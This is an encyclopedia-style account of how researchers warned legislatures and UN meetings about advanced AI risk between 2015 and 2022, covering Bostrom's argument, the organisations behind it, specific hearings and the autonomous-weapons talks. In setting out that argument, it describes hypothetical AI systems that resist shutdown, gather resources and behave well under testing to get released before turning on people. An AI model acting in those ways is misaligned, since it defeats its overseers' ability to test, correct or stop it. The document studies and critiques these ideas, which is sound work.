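# Expert testimony on advanced AI risk before legislatures and government commissions, 2015–2022

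## The argument, the organisations and the official settings

Between 2015 and 2022, a small number of researchers and technology executives spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) to parliaments, congressional committees, government commissions and United Nations meetings. They mostly discussed ordinary policy matters such as jobs, privacy and research funding. Some also warned that AI systems might one day become capable enough to escape human control, and that this could end in human extinction. Their warning concerned superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The stage before it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as people across most intellectual tasks.

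Most of these witnesses drew on one argument, whose best-known statement is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Witnesses shortened and adapted his argument for officials, who seldom heard all of it.

### The argument in six parts

1. Human-level AI is possible, at a date nobody knows. Bostrom drew on surveys of four groups of specialists, who estimated when a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their combined median answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. He warned that the samples were small, and he thought the respondents gave too little weight to late dates.

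2. Once machines reach that level, their abilities may rise fast. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the reason in 1965. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine still, and that one could do the same again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The specialists were cautious about its speed, with a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and 75 per cent within thirty. Bostrom thought a quick transition likelier than they did.

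3. Intelligence and goals can vary independently. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and nothing in that skill settles what the ends are. The thesis concerns what is possible. It does not imply that engineers could easily install a goal of their choosing.

4. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown. A machine that somebody switches off cannot finish its task. If somebody rewrites its goals, it will stop pursuing the present ones. Extra energy, matter and computing power help with almost anything. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and his list of such intermediate aims also includes better technology and greater intelligence. Nobody has to program a wish to survive.

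5. The result could be human extinction. People consist of useful matter, they depend on resources that the machine could use, and they might try to turn it off. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's reasoning, words the conclusion carefully: catastrophe is "a plausible *default* outcome" of an intelligence explosion. That is a claim about what could well happen if nobody takes steps to prevent it.

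6. So researchers should solve the control problem first. As Betz sets it out, they can either limit what a system is able to do or choose what it aims at. Bostrom distrusts limits, because a much better planner may find a way round them that the designers missed. That leaves the choice of aims. The usual word for success here is alignment: the system pursues what its makers or users intend.

Bostrom combines the parts of the argument in a short example. Suppose engineers build a machine whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi, and it grows far more capable than they are. Its intelligence gives it no reason to drop this odd goal. It can calculate more digits with more computers and none if it is shut down, so it has reason to gather hardware and protect itself. While people can still stop it, it cooperates with them because that yields the most digits. The machine never hates anyone,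 but if it comes to expect more digits from a world without people, it stops cooperating. By then its makers have lost the chance to give it a better goal.

The third part of the argument is the easiest to defend because it claims so little, though Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong argued for only a narrower version of it in *General Purpose Intelligence*. That a superintelligent machine could have a terrible goal does not mean engineers are likely to build one. They would surely test it first, but Bostrom replies that a machine able to plan would behave well under test whatever its goals were, because good behaviour would get it released. His reply is coherent, but if good behaviour under test counts for little, it is hard to say what evidence of safety a legislator should ask for.

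Other critics disputed the second and fourth parts. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) accepted that AI advances in steps but argued that many steps amount to a slope, which makes a sudden explosion less likely. Eric Drexler, who worked at FHI itself, argued in 2019 that for many purposes there is little need for a system with its own goals. If he was right, developers could get much of the benefit of superintelligence without building the kind of machine in the pi example.

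The argument also does not settle whether to fund AI research or restrain it, even for a minister who accepts all six parts. Betz finds in the book a principle that governments should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which seems to favour delay. He also finds a counter-argument that society will prepare seriously only once it sees a large research effort under way. On this view, an effort that starts early will take longer to succeed, which gives society more time to prepare.

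### The organisations

Six organisations recur in the record. They shared donors, projects and sometimes staff, so a committee that counts them separately may overestimate how many independent bodies agree.

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from the technology author James Martin, part of a gift to Oxford that the profile *the misfit prodigy* puts at more than £70 million. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024), a colleague, estimates that Martin's school at Oxford supplied 60 per cent of the institute's funds up to 2016, with the insurer Amlin and private donors giving a fifth each. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, then became the main funder, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. (The institute closed in 2024.) FHI first tried to persuade government officials that existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the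 permanent loss of humanity's prospects, were a proper subject for policy. By 2016 it also wanted states and companies to coordinate, because it feared that a race between AI projects would reward haste over safety.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer and House of Lords member Martin Rees, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn provided the seed money, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the first executive director. CSER pressed governments to plan for several kinds of rare catastrophe, including engineered disease. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed at Cambridge in 2016, funded by a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. FHI received a share of the grant. The new centre studied both long-term concerns and near-term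 ones such as bias and privacy, and it wanted AI policy to draw on the humanities and social sciences as well as engineering.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American organisation whose founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Tallinn. Its web notice about a conference session, *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* (2015), states that FLI was founded in 2014 to steer powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks. In January 2015 FLI published an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI, which Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers signed. The letter was milder than its reputation, as it called for research to make AI systems do what people want and to avoid "pitfalls", but did not ask any government for a law. Musk gave FLI $10 million for such research that month, and Sandberg records that FHI researchers won $1.8 million in the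 first round of grants. FLI later made stronger requests to governments, and by 2026 Tegmark was calling on lawmakers to put "red lines" for AI into law.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California is the oldest of the six. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Private donors funded it, including Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel. It worked on the mathematics of controlling very capable systems and in these years asked little of governments beyond support for that kind of research. Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. It was the only one of the six that set out to build AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019. OpenAI wanted governments to measure AI progress and fund research, and unlike the others, it had a commercial stake in the rules.

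### How officials take evidence

People who deal with governments use the word "testimony" loosely. Bryson lists under it both a panel talk she gave for an all-party parliamentary group and a five-page document she sent to a House of Lords committee. All-party groups are informal gatherings of members who share an interest, and ministers don't have to reply to them. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes one such meeting, held one evening in July 2017, which committed nobody to any action. Rees chaired it, and Bostrom and Bryson were among the speakers. The question was "How do we make AI safe for humans?", which invited the six-part argument about as directly as any politician did.

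Oral evidence to a select committee carries more weight. Its members decide whom to call, with advice from their clerks and specialist advisers. The witness answers questions in public, staff transcribe the answers, the committee publishes a report, and the government customarily replies. In the US Congress, the chair, who comes from the majority party, picks most of the witnesses, and the minority usually picks at least one. Each witness sends a written statement in advance, summarises it in about five minutes and then takes questions. An invitation of either kind shows that somebody inside the institution wanted to hear from that person, though not necessarily about extinction.

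Written evidence is easier to give, since in most inquiries anyone may submit it. The Lords committee on AI had 13 members and received 223 pieces. Staff sort and summarise that many submissions, and a committee can publish one that no member has read. A citation in the final report or an invitation to appear is better evidence that someone read a submission. FHI, CSER, FLI and an allied Oxford group, the Global Priorities Project, sent a joint submission to a Commons inquiry in 2016, and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists it among the papers from witnesses whom the members questioned. A US agency's request for information works in much the same way as a British call for written evidence, and a submission to one likewise doesn't show that anyone read it.

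Oral and written evidence from the same people could differ. *Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary by the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network on a Lords report, noted that Bostrom "didn't go into the risks" as a witness, while his institute's written evidence was explicit about long-term safety.

A side event at the United Nations is a meeting that a member state or agency holds alongside an official session. The hosts choose the speakers, and the meeting takes no decisions. Later accounts tend not to distinguish side events from official sessions. Sandberg, for example, writes that Bostrom was invited "to address the UN 70th General Assembly", but the October 2015 meeting was a side event.

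Private briefings are the hardest to assess because they leave almost no record. They may well influence officials more than public hearings do, since an official can ask a naive question without an audience. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* mentions consultations with the UK Prime Minister's office, the Finnish Foreign Ministry and the US Department of Defense, among others, but doesn't report what anyone said. This is the institute's own account, and it supports no conclusion beyond the meetings having taken place.

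Transcripts also need careful reading. Parliament first posts an uncorrected version, and the notice on one House of Lords transcript gives members and witnesses 14 days to send corrections. Even a corrected transcript can contain slips, as the one of Bostrom's 2014 appearance does.

### The Digital Skills Committee, 22 July 2014

That summer, weeks after *Superintelligence* came out in Britain, a House of Lords committee on digital skills called Bostrom as a witness. The committee was examining whether the British workforce was ready for new technology. The advance notice, UK Parliament's *Is the UK ready for the technologies of the future?* (2014), listed likely questions on big data, skills shortages and inequality, but none on dangers from AI. Bostrom sat beside a manager from a supercomputing centre and a director of the government's innovation agency. The first title the committee gave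 him was director of an Oxford programme on future technology, where Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had produced their much-quoted estimate that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs. The committee probably invited him more because of that work than because of the book.

*Revised transcript of evidence taken before The Select Committee on Digital Skills* (2014) contains fourteen numbered questions. The chairman, Baroness Morgan, opened by asking how the digital world would change over the next five, ten and fifteen years. Bostrom distinguished familiar, steady innovation from advances in machine intelligence. The corrected text quotes him as finding "a lot more certainty" about the pace of those advances, but he almost certainly said or meant the opposite, because a few lines later he speaks of "a great deal of uncertainty". Asked how far policymakers understood the changes under way,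 he answered "To a very small extent, I think." Members also asked him about rights over personal data, what parties should put in their election manifestos, skills and broadband.

Only one member, the sociologist Lord Giddens, brought up the book, asking Bostrom to say a little about it. Bostrom replied that humans hold power over other animals because of somewhat better brains, and that machines with better general intelligence would hold power for the same reason. He thought there was a fair probability of this happening by mid-century, or at least by 2100. He spoke of "enormous dangers" and said the key was to set up the initial conditions so that an intelligence explosion would be "survivable". He covered the first part of the argument and touched on the second, fifth and sixth. He left out the third and fourth, which explain why a machine that nobody meant to be hostile would be a threat,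 and no peer asked about this.

Giddens then moved on to jobs, and Bostrom responded with the morning's only remark relevant to policy on superintelligence. He said that faster progress in computing looked good for people alive now because it helped the economy, but that it was not clear anyone should want it for the sake of humanity's long-term future, since it would bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. He called that "a bigger discussion", and the committee did not pursue it.

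At the end of the session, Lord Lucas asked each witness to name one change they would urge the government to make. Bostrom suggested, without mentioning AI safety, that Britain recruit talented young people from poorer countries as a company recruits staff, with a route to citizenship for those who started businesses. The chairman called it "a controversial note on which to end".

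## United Nations bodies, 2015–2021

Bostrom spoke about superintelligence to diplomats at the United Nations headquarters in New York, alongside Max Tegmark of FLI, just over a year after the Digital Skills Committee dropped the subject. Earlier that year, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had addressed a UN meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Governments continued to discuss autonomous weapons for years but gave little attention to superintelligence.

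### The New York side event, 7 October 2015

Georgia's mission to the UN and the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) organised the New York meeting, which mainly covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) materials. Georgia was the first country to adopt a national plan for CBRN risks with UNICRI's help, and it wanted to share its experience. According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), 130 people attended from more than 65 countries, about a third of the UN's member states.

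UNICRI argued for including AI because terrorists might use autonomous machines to deliver CBRN materials. That concern was about misuse, whereas Tegmark and Bostrom had come to talk about AI that people could no longer control. UNICRI's account of the day names neither of them and does not mention superintelligence. They also spoke late. Tegmark starts nearly two hours into the video and Bostrom follows twenty minutes later, according to *AI safety at the United Nations* (Tegmark, 2015).

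Gizmodo published the fullest report of Bostrom's talk. He told the meeting that human activity threatens humanity's future over the next century far more than natural disasters do. He argued that people have survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes but have no such record with technologies they have yet to invent. Superintelligence was his main example, and he called the "control problem" its most critical difficulty. He said the solutions that first occur to people "turn out to fail" on closer examination, and that a working one has to exist before anybody builds a superintelligence.

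Bostrom ended by calling for a new field of research on the control problem, staffed by leading mathematicians and computer scientists, and for close collaboration between safety researchers and AI developers. He also wanted every long-range AI project to adopt a "common good principle", under which superintelligence would be developed for all of humanity rather than for particular individuals or companies. None of these requests needed a decision by the UN. A delegate who was fully convinced could ask a science ministry for money, but had no treaty to propose or text to amend.

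Gizmodo's report, like Bostrom's answer to the Lords, doesn't explain why a machine that nobody meant to be hostile would be a threat. The report is short, so Bostrom may well have given an explanation that it left out. Delegates who missed that explanation could easily have understood his warning as a more dramatic version of UNICRI's.

Less is on record about Tegmark's talk. Gizmodo reports that both men thought AI could greatly benefit society and asked how it might get out of control, but it attributes no specific request to Tegmark. The article's line about AI "outsmarting financial markets" comes from a piece he had written the year before with Hawking, Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. The nearest guide to his thinking is *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (Tegmark, 2016), an essay from three months later that describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom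 with which people manage it.

Gizmodo also misdates the meeting to 14 October. UNICRI and the Future of Humanity Institute both give 7 October, and Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015), published on 12 October, places it in the previous week. The mistake probably came from the date of Tegmark's post, 14 October.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom spoke at a side event in 2015 while the General Assembly was in session in the same building. The Assembly had not called either man and had no obligation to respond to what they said. Two sources make the more consequential error of misrepresenting what kind of meeting it was. The headline of *Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom speak to the UN* (2015), a post on the technology site 33rd Square, gives the wrong impression, although its first sentence correctly names Georgia's mission as an organiser.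 *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations*, a set of slides by UNICRI's adviser Beridze (2016), lists the event under "At the General Assembly".

### What UNICRI did next

UNICRI was already interested in AI before the side event, having launched its AI and robotics programme in early 2015. The event may have added superintelligence to the topics its staff mentioned.

On 30 November 2015, UNICRI briefed delegates in The Hague alongside the annual conference on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, co-hosted the briefing. Most of it concerned practical matters, such as robots that could detect chemicals where inspectors cannot safely go, and opportunities for criminals and terrorists. But UNICRI's *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015) also records that progress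 towards artificial general intelligence or superintelligence "may even pose societal risks of an existential nature". It was unusual for a UN body to publish such a statement in 2015. The document does not explain how the risk would arise or propose a way to deal with it.

A year later Irakli Beridze, the UNICRI adviser, gave the idea one slide, titled "An Existential Risk?". The slides before it covered a drone carrying radioactive material that had landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office, and drones over French nuclear sites. An institute concerned with crime understandably found those easier to work on.

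UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, announced a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in September 2016. The Netherlands agreed a year later to host it in The Hague (UNICRI, 2017), and it formally launched in July 2019 (UNICRI, 2019). The centre worked on policing and crime, although International Business Times' *Robots and artificial intelligence could destabilise the world, warns UN research institute* had made it sound, before it opened, like a body for the largest dangers. With INTERPOL, it produced a toolkit for the responsible use of AI by police, which GFCE's *The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI)* lists among its main projects. On the centre's fifth anniversary, UNICRI (2022) summed up its purpose as understanding how AI can serve justice and security and how malicious actors may misuse it. The centre had kept UNICRI's original reason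 for putting AI on the New York programme but had dropped Bostrom's control problem.

### Russell in Geneva, 2015

The Geneva talks concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. States first discussed autonomous weapons under the convention in 2014. By then Human Rights Watch and other groups had formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its members included Article 36, whose Richard Moyes later gave evidence on autonomous weapons to the 2016 House of Commons inquiry. Human Rights Watch (2015) told delegates that the talks should end in a sixth protocol to the convention, banning fully autonomous weapons.

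Russell had joined the debate after an unexpected email from Human Rights Watch in 2013. On 13 April 2015, he was one of three experts who opened the technical discussion before delegates from 90 countries. He had been invited to present in the official meeting, which gave his presentation a standing that the New York talks lacked. However, the meeting was informal and had no mandate to negotiate.

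Russell (2022) recalls that his task was to explain autonomy, judge whether autonomous weapons were feasible, and weigh the case for and against them. He compared autonomy to a chess program. People write the program, but it soon reaches positions nobody has seen and chooses which piece to take without human input. An autonomous weapon likewise selects targets from what its camera detects after launch, which the person who launched it could not know. The machine does not need to be conscious or malicious to do this. Campaigners were saying that such weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while Russell's colleagues in robotics told him 18 months at most.

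Russell's main argument was that autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could launch huge numbers of them without supervising each one. A flying machine smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container might hold a million such machines. He expected this argument to move governments more than appeals to morality, because it concerned their own security.

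Russell did raise loss of control, at least briefly. An account in The New Atlantis (2015), by a campaigner who was present and had himself spoken for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, reports that he asked whether, "given long-term concerns about the controllability of artificial intelligence", people should begin by arming it. The question links weapons to loss of control more clearly than anything the New York organisers managed, but it seems to have been an aside. When he addressed Dutch members of parliament four years later, in *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to the Tweede Kamer* (Russell, 2019), he said that he was following the outline of his Geneva addresses, and he did not mention superintelligence.

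Delegates did not follow up on the aside. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), the campaign's record of the week, lists their questions. Canada asked how the weapons might fit into deterrence, Cuba asked about harm to civilians and the environment, and Sierra Leone asked how to keep a human involved. Ireland came closest to following up the next day, when it asked a different panel whether a weapon could learn something with unintended consequences and whether the learning was itself dangerous.

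China may have been an exception. The New Atlantis also reports that its opening statement cited warnings by Russell and Hawking about "superintelligent" AI escaping control. If so, this was a rare case of a major power raising the matter in a UN meeting in 2015. The evidence is thin, because the writer had missed most of the opening statements and China's was not yet online. Wareham's summary of the same statement mentions China's concerns about "cold-blooded killing" and the strategic balance, but not superintelligence.

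Countries reacted to the proposed ban according to their national interests. Russell was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but unpopular with the Americans and British, who he suspected wanted to keep their military lead. The UK said that such weapons "do not exist and may never exist" and that existing law was sufficient. Only the United States and Israel said openly that they might acquire them.

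### "Slaughterbots", 2017

Russell decided that he could not win the argument with slides. In July 2015 he helped launch an open letter, which FLI hosted, calling for a ban. By his count, 4,667 AI researchers eventually signed it. He then turned to film. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a very senior US defence official had assured him there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Russell had not warned of that risk; he wanted people to picture swarms of small, obedient machines, and any talk of AI escaping control made that harder.

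This put him in an odd position, because he took the other danger seriously too. At a World Economic Forum session in September 2015 on what would happen if machine intelligence advanced beyond its creators' control, Russell (2015), in *What if*, began his answer with autonomous weapons.

FLI paid for the film, *Slaughterbots*, which lasts under eight minutes. In it, a chief executive demonstrates a tiny drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into a dummy's skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones against students and members of the US Congress. Russell appears at the end to urge action, warning that "the window to act is closing fast" (Common Dreams, 2017).

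Russell showed the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017, the day a formal Group of Governmental Experts on the weapons first met. The screening was another side event, and United Nations' *Session Program* (2017) lists a two-hour lunchtime slot for the campaign. By Russell's account, the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing "science fiction", since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell thought this plainly false. A Turkish manufacturer had unveiled an armed drone, the Kargu, earlier that year, and he told Crowder that a wartime crash programme could produce something like the film's weapon in less than two years.

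Eighty-six countries took part in the official meeting. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) counts 22 states in favour of a ban by the end. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, wanted negotiations on new law. The United States and Britain called a ban premature, and Israel and Russia also opposed one. France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration. A representative of the AI company DeepMind told delegates that the company supported a ban.

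Delegates often spoke of "losing control", but they meant something narrower than Bostrom did. *Losing control* (Acheson, 2017) records a debate about whether soldiers and commanders would keep "meaningful human control" over each use of force, and who would answer for a mistake. Even a perfectly obedient drone swarm fails that test if nobody approves its targets. At the end of the week, the chair, Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, tried to calm critics of the slow pace. His assurance became the headline of the Guardian's *'Robots are not taking over,' says head of UN body* (2017).

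### Why weapons got a forum and loss of control did not

Several governments in Geneva insisted that autonomous weapons did not exist but kept meeting about them, so a preference for present dangers over speculative ones does not explain the diplomats' interest. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which they met, had already banned a weapon in advance, with a 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

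The better explanation is that an existing forum could take up the weapons question. The convention already held annual meetings, and its members had used expert groups for two decades to prepare rules on landmines and similar weapons. The laws of war supplied questions that any foreign ministry lawyer could work on, such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian. The campaign sent 50 people to the 2015 meeting and asked for one specific document, a request that sympathetic states could put forward as their own.

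Bostrom and Tegmark had no treaty to work with, because none covered very capable civilian AI, and their host government was mainly interested in CBRN plans. UNICRI could hold briefings and train police, but it could not negotiate. Bostrom's requests were sensible, but they included nothing that a sympathetic state could formally propose. FLI learned to work in both settings, but it had a ban to request only in Geneva.

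The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision, and it cancelled sessions planned for earlier in 2017 because members had not paid their dues. Russell told Crowder that a ban within ten years was less likely than not. In late 2019 Tegmark gathered supporters and opponents of a ban at his house in Boston, where they discussed prohibiting only small weapons aimed at people and letting the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. The 2021 round of official talks failed, with the United States offering a non-binding code of conduct. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum co-sponsored by FLI called for treaty negotiations to begin that November, according to a notice on FLI's website.

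### Digital cooperation, 2018–2021

Gill went from the weapons talks to helping run the secretariat of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up in July 2018. The philanthropist Melinda Gates and the Alibaba founder Jack Ma led the panel. Its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), covered internet access, human rights and online security as well as AI. Its recommendation on AI, 3C, called for systems whose decisions people can explain, for people to remain accountable for how those systems are used, and for audits to check this. It also said that life-and-death decisions should not be delegated to machines, which is close to what campaigners had been asking for in Geneva. The report did not address AI that exceeds human ability or resists correction.

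FLI was a formal "co-champion" of that recommendation in the follow-up, alongside the governments of France and Finland. This gave it a recognised place in consultations on how to carry the recommendation out, but no authority over the UN's final text. Guterres's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020) promised an advisory body to promote AI that was, among other things, "safe", a word that could cover loss of control and almost any other concern about AI. He did not appoint the body until 2023, the year the Security Council began holding briefings on AI.

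## The House of Commons inquiry of 2016

In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. The inquiry would end in a report to which ministers would by custom reply, whereas no government had to respond to what its diplomats heard in New York. According to the committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), members chose the subject after they asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and it could not produce one.

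The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee invited submissions on jobs and skills, how well Britain was exploiting the technology, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. Anyone worried about losing control of AI had to raise it as an ethical issue. The committee received 67 submissions and questioned 12 witnesses, in sessions on 24 May and 28 June. Only one of the witnesses, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at FHI, came from an organisation concerned with existential risk. For the June session the committee called witnesses on work, education and industry, including Michael Osborne, who co-wrote the much-quoted estimate of jobs at risk from automation.

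### The "Terminator" question

Four witnesses appeared on the first panel before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May. Rob Buckingham ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and Philip Nelson chaired Research Councils UK, which distributed public money for science. Nick Jennings spoke for a Royal Society working group on machine learning, and Stephen Muggleton for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to the transcript, the committee's chair, Nicola Blackwood, began with Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" and contrasted it with the view that general AI was still decades away. Jennings replied that narrow AI was already in people's phones, but general AI was "an extremely long way away".

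Jim Dowd, a Labour member, asked the panel how anyone could ensure that a system that learns and adapts is learning what its makers intended. Muggleton said that engineers needed a way to find the exact point of failure and retrain the system. Jennings said that engineers could already prove some properties of fixed software, but that nobody really knew how to do this for adaptive systems in general, so basic research was needed. Nelson agreed and called it a fundamental problem.

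Graham Stringer, also Labour, then apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question", which was whether AI and robotics might get out of control "even in the middle distance", as Skynet does in the film, and if not, why not. Buckingham thought it unwise to rule out great changes over a very long time, but said science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth. Jennings went further and said nobody in the room would be troubled by such a thing in their lifetime, because the leap from existing methods was very difficult and "we just do not know how to do it". Stringer pressed them on the more distant future. Nelson said the future was notoriously difficult to predict, and Stringer pointed out that Nelson was not ruling it out. Nelson answered that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away".

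If nobody knows how to build general AI, as Jennings said, then nobody can be confident that it will take longer than a lifetime, or that it will come soon. Nelson assumed that regulators would know what to require, although he had just agreed that nobody could verify a learning system in general. In fairness to both, Stringer had asked about a weapons system that becomes self-aware and turns on people. Bostrom feared a machine that pursues a harmless-sounding goal too well, and the panel could dismiss Stringer's scenario without considering that one.

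Near the end, Dowd asked whether engineers could build in something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, with an absolute ban on harming people that overrode every other instruction. Buckingham pointed out that Asimov's stories are about how the laws fail. Nelson mentioned five principles that a research council workshop had written to replace the laws, but could not recite them. Those principles are mostly about how people should design and use robots, so they would not have answered Dowd's question. Blackwood thanked the panel and drew the committee back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

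### Cotton-Barratt's answers

The committee paired Cotton-Barratt with Richard Moyes of Article 36, one of the groups campaigning at the Geneva weapons talks. Moyes said he had "no idea" about the future of general AI. About a third of the panel's 29 questions concerned weapons. In its written submission, *Ensuring meaningful human control, in the face of the weaponisation of robotics*, Article 36 had asked for a broad review of British policy on autonomous weapons, so that defence interests alone would not decide that policy. Moyes wanted the government to help define how much control a person must keep over each use of force.

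Blackwood asked how close intelligent general-purpose machines were. Cotton-Barratt said that it was extremely hard to be confident, and cited surveys of people who work on AI. He said that the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving within the 2020s. He added that people who choose to work in the field may be optimists, but that they know the technology better than outsiders do. Blackwood then omitted these qualifications when she told Moyes that "the potential for artificial general intelligence in the 2020s is 10%".

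Nobody remarked that this fitted badly with what Jennings had said. A 40-year-old in the room would be between 64 and 74 at the dates Cotton-Barratt gave for even odds. Cotton-Barratt himself twice said that he agreed with the previous panel, once about the benefits to come and once about how far AI might spread through daily life. Blackwood ended the session by saying that both panels had given the same clear message, that the technology was at an early stage.

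She also asked what legislators should be thinking about immediately. Cotton-Barratt said it was too early for a definitive answer to many of the long-term questions, and "as legislators you should not be trying to create one". But he said they should check that any rules they made for the next few years would still work if AI systems became radically more capable, because early arrangements tend to stick and other countries might copy them. The advice was sensible but hard to apply, since he named no existing or proposed rule that would fail the test. He came closest to an example later, when he suggested that a machine might decide small matters alone but should consult a person about anything important enough.

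Cotton-Barratt was more tentative about weapons. Tania Mathias had asked Moyes whether autonomous weapons might have advantages, such as fewer deaths from friendly fire. Cotton-Barratt suggested that allowing machines to decide to take lives might be "a natural bright line" that society should think carefully before crossing, even if crossing it looked beneficial in the short term. He then called the issue complicated and said he was not sure. Like Russell's aside in Geneva, the suggestion connected weapons to long-term control, and it prompted no follow-up.

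Stringer asked Cotton-Barratt how anyone could verify that a system able to learn and plan was still doing what its makers intended. Cotton-Barratt said that this needed more research. He gave the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March, and said that people understood how it learned but not how it thought about the game. Stringer asked whether this would limit the use of such systems in surgery. Cotton-Barratt replied, "It could", which Stringer called "a political answer". Cotton-Barratt then conceded that patients might accept an opaque system if statistics showed it to be safer. He thought that society should perhaps be unhappy with that trade-off, and that researchers should try to make it unnecessary.

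Blackwood asked whether verification research was scarce because it was too early or because too few people were doing it. The witness said it was mostly because too few people were doing it, and gave the best argument of the session for starting early. He said it would be premature to study the safety of most technologies this far ahead, because research is easier once there is something built to examine, and that AI was an exception only because its effects might be so extreme. This answers the objection that the research is premature, but only for someone who already accepts that the effects could be extreme, and he had said little to establish that.

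A Conservative member, Chris Green, raised alignment himself, asking how designers could achieve "a value alignment" between machines and human moral codes. Cotton-Barratt said that many of the people worried about the long term were working on how to keep systems acting in human interests once they are too powerful for people to understand and monitor everything they do. He said researchers were still drawing up agendas and breaking the problem into smaller questions. Green said that computer scientists and social scientists should work together more, and Cotton-Barratt agreed.

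He returned to alignment in his last answer. He said that it might turn out to be easy or hard, and that reasonable people held each view, but that nobody should assume it was easy. He asked the government to support academic research on the question or perhaps conduct its own studies.

He did not mention superintelligence or extinction, which his colleagues discussed openly in their academic work. He explained Stephen Hawking's remark that AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and added that it could also be "somewhere in the middle". He presented two of the six parts of Bostrom's argument, the possibility of human-level AI and the need for early research, but left out the intelligence explosion and the reasons why a machine might gather resources or resist shutdown. The members therefore learned that alignment might be difficult, but not why a failure could be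 irreversible.

### The surveys behind the dates

Cotton-Barratt did not name the surveys he cited, but his figures match those from the four surveys that Bostrom drew on in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom and Vincent Müller conducted those surveys in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked respondents to estimate when a machine would be able to do most human jobs, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

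| Group | Asked | Replied | Median year for a 10% chance | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 |
| People at two Oxford conferences on AGI, 2012 | 111 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 |
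| All four groups | 549 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 |

Fewer than a third of those approached replied, and people who thought the question foolish had little reason to. Two-thirds of the replies came from conference attendees. The largest group had travelled to Oxford for meetings on AGI hosted by FHI, so its members were unlikely to think the prospect remote. Only 29 replies came from the leading researchers whom a member of parliament would probably think of as experts.

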